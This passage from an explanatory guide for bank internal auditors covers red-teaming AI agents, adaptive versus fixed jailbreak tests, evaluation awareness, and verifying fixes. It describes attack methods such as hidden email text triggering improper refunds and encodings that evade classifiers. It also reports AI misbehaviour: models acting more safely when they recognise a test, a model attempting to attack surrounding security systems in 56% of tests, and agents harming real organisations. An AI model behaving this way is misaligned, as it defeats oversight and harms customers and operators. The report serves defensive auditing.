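The competition also showed that what testing finds can depend heavily on one person. One of the 464 participants contributed the entire group of attacks that applied most widely, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. A bank that hires three testers can't count on any of them finding such attacks.

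### Why fixed test sets make systems look safer

CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that a model can resist a fixed list of known attacks and still fail against new ones. Other studies have found that this gap can be very large when they test with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees what fails and changes the attack.

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They used adaptive search, in which a program proposes an attack, scores the result and revises the attack, and also held a competition with more than 500 participants. One defence had let through 2% of the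 attacks on a standard fixed list, but the adaptive search got through 96% of the time.

A zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks may not even show that the defence did anything. The standard fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini even without an added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports the same problem with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, where a fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without an added defence. A supplier could attach a useless filter to either model and truthfully advertise an attack success rate of about zero. The auditor should therefore also ask for the result with the filter off.

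The attackers in the 2025 study had large computing budgets and often knew how the defence worked. Many fraudsters will have less, so the 96% figure doesn't predict the bank's losses. But the bank can't assume that attackers won't learn how its filter works, because the supplier describes it in a brochure. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern with smaller numbers. Defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That comparison probably overstates the gap, because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases selected as vulnerable and the fixed ones ran on 420.

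Automated attacks are not enough by themselves either. Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favoured the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and two others did worse than the search. A bank that can afford only one human tester should probably buy a search program as well, because each will find things the other misses.

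Public competitions give an idea of what large numbers of attackers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every kind of task. When the organisers reran a selection of the best attacks, most models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the tasks after one attempt, and in nearly all of them within ten. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded about 27% of the time, compared with about 6% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

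Models had become harder to attack by the next competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe. The results aren't directly comparable, because participants also had to hide the attack from the user. They made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 tasks on which it was scored.

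The organisers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition. A test set built from attacks on weak models would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score while people were breaking it.

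Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The benchmark behind the Opus 5 figures grew out of this work. TechFeed reports that it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an earlier benchmark that Claude models had almost completely solved. Opus 5's low score shows real progress against those attacks. But because the list of attacks is fixed, the score doesn't show how Opus 5 would do against someone writing new attacks for it.

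A bank also cannot assume that a result will hold for the next version of a model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured attack success rates of 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for the newer Fable 5, but 8.19% for a minor update, Fable 5.1. Fable 5's rate was lower than Fable 5.1's partly because it refused to answer more often. Once the researchers allowed for this, the two Fable models were much closer.

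The auditor should look at both the attack success rate and the share of honest requests that succeed, because an agent that refuses everything is very hard to attack but useless to customers. In the 2025 study, a filter called PIGuard stopped more adaptive attacks than most, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%.

### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves with testers as it does with customers, which has become less certain. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the most capable models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them. If a model is more careful during a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it behaves in everyday use, and more attempts of the same kind won't help.

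Anthropic decided not to publish full results from three extreme scenarios, one of which tempted a model to commit blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that it was in a test and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative (Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

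Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the most obviously dangerous tasks may make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so suspicion may not be the cause of the lower rate. In one episode, the model noted that it was in a simulated evaluation and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

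Experiments are better evidence. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. The two results are compatible because what a model writes about a test may differ from its internal representation of it.

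A model's silence about being tested isn't reassuring, because it may recognize a test without saying so. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. Anthropic also says its Mythos 5 model doesn't always state such awareness.

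Recognising a test may matter less for a refund agent than for a model in a blackmail scenario, but the bank can easily make a test obvious with customers called "Test User 1", empty account histories and 50 refund requests in a row. The auditor can ask for realistic accounts and for attacks mixed in with ordinary emails. If the supplier lets the bank see the model's reasoning, she can have someone search it for remarks about testing and compare the failure rates with and without them. EvalDetectBench can also measure how easily models recognise a given set of tests. If the agent fails less often when it mentions a test, she should report the higher failure rate, from the runs without such remarks, as the better guide to what customers will experience.

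### What the auditor may write after a clean test

An auditor can't avoid reaching a conclusion just because no test proves that a system is safe. Under Standard 14.2, if she finds no difference between the criteria and what the evidence shows, and decides that no further analysis is needed, she must give assurance on whether the controls are effective. The wording of that assurance has to match the evidence.

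| Evidence | She may write | She may not write |
|---|---|---|
| None of 300 Polish plain-text emails succeeded | "Emails of this kind succeed at most about 1% of the time, if the attempts were independent" | "The agent resists attacks in Polish" |
| The agent passed a fixed list of attacks | "The agent withstood these known attacks" | "The agent is secure against prompt injection" |
| One firm attacked for 35 days and failed | "This firm, with this access, found no way to obtain a refund" | "Attackers can't obtain a refund" |
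| Nobody tested images in Polish | "We have no evidence about images in Polish" | "We found no weaknesses in images" |

The criterion can also be impossible to verify. If the bank's policy states that no customer can ever trick the agent into paying a refund, no amount of testing could show that the agent complies. The auditor should ask the board for a criterion that can be checked against evidence, such as a maximum success rate for known attacks and a limit on how much the agent can pay out.

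*RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, is a good model for her wording. An adaptive attack program made no progress against the defence, but it had received no feedback to improve its attacks with. The paper therefore doesn't count this as evidence of robustness, and it claims protection only against fixed attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar warning, added six days after publication, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

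For the invented bank, the auditor's paragraph on Polish emails might read:

> In March, external testers sent the agent 300 plain-text emails in Polish, with the refund function and the email filter switched on. None produced an improper refund. If the attempts were independent, attacks of this kind succeed at most about 1% of the time. But the emails came from 12 templates, so the limit is probably higher. Nobody tested Polish text in images. This conclusion applies to the agent's 1 March version and no longer holds if the model, its instructions or its tools change.

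The chief audit executive may later learn that the testers recorded the filter's setting incorrectly. If the error is significant by criteria she and the board have agreed on, Standard 11.4 requires her to promptly send a correction to everyone who received the original report.

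## Confirming that findings were fixed

After testers report a weakness, someone has to fix it and someone else has to check that the fix works. The White House Accord requires its signatories to remediate issues, but it doesn't explain how a company would show that it had done so. The audit profession's rules on follow-up are more specific, but they don't mention AI, and a fix to a language model can fail in ways that a fix to an ordinary control can't.

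### From the report to a decision

Each finding needs a record that tracks it to closure, the decision that the organisation has either fixed the weakness or formally accepted the remaining risk. The table shows the record for one of the 11 weaknesses that testers found in how the invented bank's agent handles emails. All its details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Text hidden in an email makes the agent pay a refund the customer isn't owed; 24 of 200 attempts succeeded (12%) |
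| Severity | Critical, because anyone can send the bank an email and the money is hard to recover |
| Owner | The head of digital banking |
| Due date | 30 April |
| Root cause | The agent can't reliably tell a customer's text from the bank's instructions, and the payment system pays whatever the agent requests |
| Fix | A filter deletes white text and blocks phrases that the testers used |
| Retest | The second line runs it, with new attacks from the external testers |
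| Decision | Open |

Under Standard 15.1, the IIA requires an audit's final report to give each finding's significance and priority, the individuals responsible for addressing it, and the planned completion date. The owner should be a person, because if it is "the AI team", no particular person has to explain a delay. An auditor can also compare the fix with the root cause before anyone runs a test. In this record they don't match, because the filter removes some hidden text, but the agent still can't identify the source of the instructions it reads and the payment system still makes payments.

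Standard 15.2 requires internal auditors to confirm that management has done what it agreed to do. They ask about progress, carry out follow-up assessments according to risk, and keep the status of each action in a tracking system. They do more work on significant findings. At the bank, the auditor might repeat part of the retest for a critical finding, read the second line's test records for a moderate one, and just ask the owner about a minor one. Management may use a different fix from the one agreed if the auditors agree that it is at least satisfactory.

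If management misses the date for fixing a finding, the auditors must obtain and document an explanation and discuss it with the chief audit executive. The executive then decides whether senior managers have, by delay or inaction, accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates, even if they signed nothing.

Auditors disagree about how much checking to do themselves. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the accountancy body ACCA, describes three methods: checking each action when management reports it complete, carrying out periodic follow-up audits, or giving assurance over management's own tracking. ACCA prefers the last, because the actions belong to management. Internal Auditor's *The fallacy of follow up audits* argues that auditors who often see a need for follow-up audits should ask why the organisation's plans keep going wrong and whether their own recommendations were vague. For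 findings about AI models, it makes sense for auditors to rely on management's tracking for most weaknesses and to check the critical ones directly.

Many AI findings come from testers whom managers hired, so internal audit may have no duty to follow them up. According to IIA Netherlands, the second line at some banks monitors the actions taken on issues raised by supervisors or other outsiders. Internal audit should then review the implementation of those actions in its own audits, as well as any acceptance of risk. The same arrangement would suit a red team's findings.

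### Who retests and who closes

The team that made the fix should test it first, because it can do so within hours. But it shouldn't close the finding on its own, because it has a deadline to meet, and if it misunderstood the weakness, its test will probably repeat the mistake.

At the invented bank, the digital-banking team reports that the fix is ready. The external testers write new attacks without seeing the fix, and the second line runs them and recommends a decision. For a critical finding, internal audit checks the evidence and reruns a sample of the attacks before anyone marks the finding closed.

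The retest needs records as detailed as those of the original test so that someone else can repeat it, and a ticket that reads "fixed, tested OK" isn't enough.

Follow-up tests are harder to time for AI than for ordinary controls. *Follow up audits and follow up process*, from ISACA, the professional body for IT auditors, advises against a follow-up audit within, say, a month, because the auditor has to see whether a control works over time. But a bank can't leave the fix for a known refund attack untested for a month. It should retest as soon as the fix is in place and again some weeks later, when the agent's instructions or the supplier's model may have changed.

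### How a fix to an AI model can fail

An engineer who corrects a faulty payment limit can inspect the code and show that it now blocks large refunds. A fix to a language model usually just makes bad behaviour less likely, and it may do so only for the attacks that the testers reported.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a narrow fix and a broad one. Government testers got past Anthropic's classifiers, which are filters that detect harmful requests, by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different forbidden requests, which encoded a harmful conversation so that the classifiers missed it. Attackers could have tried another encoding if Anthropic had blocked only that one, so Anthropic restructured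 the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness. The testers had also built a system that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. An attacker with such a system can quickly get around a fix that covers only one wording.

A fix can also block harmless requests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests of the model's safeguards by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In OpenAI's own broader tests, Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. The increase appeared in biology, where SecureBio was testing, so a check on normal use has to include honest requests that resemble the attack. For the bank, that means genuine refund emails, including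 some with hidden text, because many companies put hidden text in newsletters that customers may forward.

A company can reduce this drawback by loosening a safeguard for users it has checked. For example, defenders write working demonstrations of software flaws to find out how serious the flaws are. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing such a demonstration with its standard safeguards, and 92% with the version for approved defenders.

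The next version of the model may undo the fix. Some of OpenAI's newer filters detect harmful content from patterns in a model's internal activity. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train the filters separately for each one. If a bank's supplier changes the model, the bank can't assume that a safeguard fitted to the old model still works.

Permanent regression tests can catch this. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. After its models compromised systems at Hugging Face, it had also built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and that Astra never did. The bank should likewise turn any real fraud its agent falls for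 into a test.

### The invented bank's retest

The bank can guard against each of these failures by closing a finding only when four conditions are met. It should set the pass marks before the retest, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results. All the figures below are invented.

| Condition | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original attack fails | No successes with the original 200 prompts | 0 of 200: pass |
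| Fresh variants fail | A success rate below 1%, with 95% confidence | 9 of 150: fail |
| Normal use continues | The share of honest refund requests completed falls by no more than 1 percentage point | 479 of 500, down from 481: pass |
| The attack becomes a permanent test | The second line runs it after every change | On the list: pass |

The first result was no successes in 200 attempts, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 1.5% (3 divided by the number of attempts). If the fix had done nothing and each attempt still had a 12% chance of succeeding, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, so the filter does stop these prompts.

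The second line was right to rerun all 200 prompts instead of only the 24 that had worked. Because a model's replies vary, some of those 24 will have succeeded by luck and would often fail on a second try even without a fix.

The fresh variants show that the weakness remains. The external testers wrote 150 emails that used the same trick in other ways, such as tiny grey letters, text in Polish and instructions in an image description. Nine succeeded, or 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 11%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the pass mark of 1%, so the finding stays open. If attempts are independent, a fraudster now needs twelve emails for a better-than-even chance of a refund, up from six before the fix.

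The 12% and 6% success rates come from different emails, so the head of digital banking can't use them to tell the board that the fix has halved the risk. To measure the effect, the second line should send the 150 new emails to a saved copy of the old agent. If 10 succeed there, the fix has had little effect, but if 45 succeed, it stops about four in five of these attacks. The bank needs this result to decide whether to improve the filter or replace it, but the finding stays open either way.

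The retest was also too small to close the finding. Even if all 150 variants had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 2%. To show a rate below 1%, the testers need about 300 independent attempts with no successes, or about 475 with one. Whoever plans a retest should do this calculation first, or the bank may pay for a test that is too small to close the finding.

Once the digital-banking team has seen the nine successful emails, it can write a filter rule for each, so the 150 emails no longer work as an unseen test. They can still serve as regression tests, but the external testers should write new emails for the next retest. OpenAI followed a similar principle with Astra. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that had produced none of the model's training data.

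The testers shouldn't see the fix before they write the variants, because they might write attacks that it happens to handle. For a critical finding, the bank could then add a tougher test by showing the fix to a skilled attacker and asking her to get round it.

It would probably be better to make the repair outside the model, by having the payment system check each refund against the customer's orders. The agent could then be fooled without the bank losing money. The retest would have to count improper payments as well as improper requests from the agent.

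### Accepting the remaining risk

The bank may decide to keep the agent running while it builds that check. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk formally, in terms specific enough for a director to disagree with. The IIA suggests that internal audit document the risk, the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, the name of the person accepting the risk, and the date of the discussion. For an AI model, the acceptance also needs the test result, the version, the largest possible loss, and the events that would end it. The bank's might read as follows (the details are invented):

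> The head of digital banking has accepted, for 60 days from 4 May, the risk that hidden text in emails can make the bank's agent pay improper refunds. In tests of the 28 April version, 9 of 150 new attacks succeeded (6%; 95% interval 3% to 11%). The agent can pay out at most £2,000 a day without an employee's approval, so the bank could lose up to £120,000. A check against customers' orders will take eight weeks to build. Internal audit is concerned because anyone can attempt the attack. This acceptance lapses if the supplier changes the model, the daily limit rises or a real attack succeeds.

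A risk acceptance with no expiry date can stay in force after the manager who signed it has left and the model it describes has been replaced. The acceptance should also make clear who would bear the loss. A bank can accept the risk of losing its own money, but if its AI agent leaks customers' data, the customers are harmed, and a manager's signature doesn't release the bank from data-protection law.

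Suppose the board tolerates losses of up to £50,000 from this kind of fraud, but the head of digital banking has accepted more than twice that. Standard 11.5 sets out what the chief audit executive does when she concludes that management has accepted too much risk. The IIA advises her to speak first to the manager responsible. If he lowers the daily limit to £500, the largest possible loss falls to £30,000, which resolves the disagreement.

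If he refuses, she must discuss the matter with senior management. If they don't resolve it, she must take it to the board, which decides what to do. Under the same standard, she is not responsible for resolving the risk, so she has no duty to switch off the agent or lower the limit herself. If she did, she would be running the control that she audits.

### Repairs that developers have described

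OpenAI has published several accounts of weaknesses that it fixed after it or government testers found them. None of the four accounts below includes all three of the starting success rate, the repair time and the retest result.

| Test | What testers found | Time to repair | Result after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | An attack that worked about 50% of the time | One business day | No rate published |
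| UK AISI on biological safeguards, from May 2025 | More than a dozen vulnerabilities | Repeated rounds until August | Attacks became harder to develop; no rate published |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | A universal jailbreak that worked 10% of the time | Not published | 0% for the same attack |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Before launch on 9 July, for those reported | UK AISI expects similar ones |

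The first case shows why a company should be ready to change a severity rating. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit them, but then found a way by combining them with agent hijacking. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in. If the company had rated each flaw separately, it might have called both minor and left them unfixed for months.

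OpenAI was right to act quickly on an attack this serious, but a repair made in one business day leaves little time to check whether variants still work, so an auditor would also want a later retest.

In the second case, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain its classifiers. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests, but UK AISI set off so many warnings while developing these techniques that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. CAISI has publicly confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements because of its evaluations, but it didn't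 publish success rates either.

Fixing one attack does not necessarily fix the weakness behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak found by OpenAI's automated search. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost as many as it solved without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10% at first and 0% after further repairs. OpenAI specified that the 0% applied to "this attack".

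UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing, often within hours. It had more help than a real attacker would, including the safety monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. A company in this position could honestly close each finding, but it should keep a separate one open for the general weakness. Otherwise, the board will see a list of completed repairs and conclude that the problem is solved.

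OpenAI tested Astra against the old jailbreaks, systematic variations on them and entirely new attacks. None of the old jailbreaks or variations succeeded on OpenAI's benchmark. The search for new attacks found more jailbreaks, and OpenAI added safeguards against them. The bank's second line could use the same three kinds of test in its retests, since a model can fail any one of them while passing the other two.

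Testers also have findings about their own work to close. After its agents acted against real people and organisations during a test, UK AISI published an update in October 2026 on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

### Findings that only the supplier can fix

The invented bank can't retrain the model it bought. If the root cause is in the model, the bank has to ask the supplier for a repair and protect itself in the meantime, for example with a lower payment limit. The finding should still have an owner at the bank, because if the record names the supplier as owner, nobody there has to chase the repair or explain the delay.

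The supplier may also disagree about severity. OpenAI's testers rate a jailbreak by how much forbidden behaviour it permits and how capable the model remains while jailbroken, and they concentrate on cyber attacks and biological weapons. An attack that makes a bank's agent pay false refunds could rank low on this scale and still be critical for the bank. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. That would help suppliers compare reports, but the bank would still need its own ratings.

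The bank should send the supplier complete records of the successful attacks, because a description is often too vague for the supplier to reproduce them. The bank should also ask for a contract that sets a deadline for a first response, requires notice of which version contains the repair, and allows enough time to test that version before the old one is withdrawn. Instead of releasing a new version, a supplier might adjust a filter on its own servers without telling anyone. The bank's attack would then stop working, and the bank wouldn't know why or whether the change was permanent.

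Switching to a new model can stop more attacks than the bank's own filter. In OpenAI's automated tests, attacks that hid instructions in outside material succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor. But OpenAI also trains its models against the kind of automated attacker it used in these tests, so the models may do less well against other attackers. The bank should run its 200 original prompts and a fresh set of variants on the new version before closing the finding.

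Several developers may share a weakness, since attacks that work on one model often work on others. Security researchers have long handled shared software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes details only after the maker has had time to fix the flaw. OpenAI did this when Astra discovered previously unknown flaws in other organisations' software, telling the maintainers and withholding the products' names while some systems might still be vulnerable.

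Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes a similar process for AI developers, who would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far cybersecurity methods could be adapted to AI safeguards. The main difficulty is that a jailbreak may never be fully fixed. A software maker can issue a patch and then publish the flaw, but an AI developer who publishes a jailbreak may give attackers a starting point for the next variant. Developers can avoid some of this risk by sharing the defence instead. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership*, for example, says the company planned to use the Frontier Model Forum to share its approach to detecting nuclear misuse.

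A bank is not a member of such a forum, but it can ask its supplier whether other customers have reported the same weakness and whether the supplier will pass on warnings from other developers.

### What the board should see

IIA-Australia's *Audit Action Close Out* (2025) recommends tracking every action until someone formally closes it and reporting progress to senior management and the audit committee. Directors can't read every record, so they need a few summary counts. Each count can mislead them, sometimes because managers have improved the number without reducing the risk. The table uses invented figures for the bank's 29 findings.

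| Measure | Bank's figure | How it can mislead | What directors should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue | 1 | Managers can move the due date | How many findings have missed their original date? |
| Reopened | 1 | A low number may mean that nobody tested again after closure | How many closed findings did someone retest this quarter? |
| Accepted | 2 | A large risk and a trivial one each count as one | What is the largest possible loss, and when does each acceptance expire? |
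| Closed without retest | 3 | Zero may mean that the team reran only the original prompts | How many retests included fresh variants? |

A rise in the number of reopened findings is also easy to misread, because it can come from better testing. If the second line starts running regression tests after every change, it will probably reopen more findings, and the agent will be safer as a result. A director who criticises the increase gives the team a reason to test less.

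Closing a finding without a retest is sometimes reasonable. If the bank has removed the function that the attack used, an auditor can confirm that it is gone. The record should give the removal as the reason for not retesting.

Of the bank's 29 findings, 18 passed a retest, 3 closed without one, 2 ended in accepted risk, and 6 are still open. A manager could correctly tell the board that the bank has resolved 79% of them (including accepted risks), closed 72% (with or without a retest) or confirmed the repair of 62%. The chief audit executive should report the 62% first and list the critical findings individually, because a single open finding could still give someone access to the bank's money even if the other 28 were fixed.

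The IIA also suggests measuring the percentage of completed actions that achieve the desired outcome. For the refund finding, the action was to install a filter, which the digital-banking team did on time. The desired outcome was that customers could no longer trick the agent into paying them, but 9 of the 150 new emails still worked.
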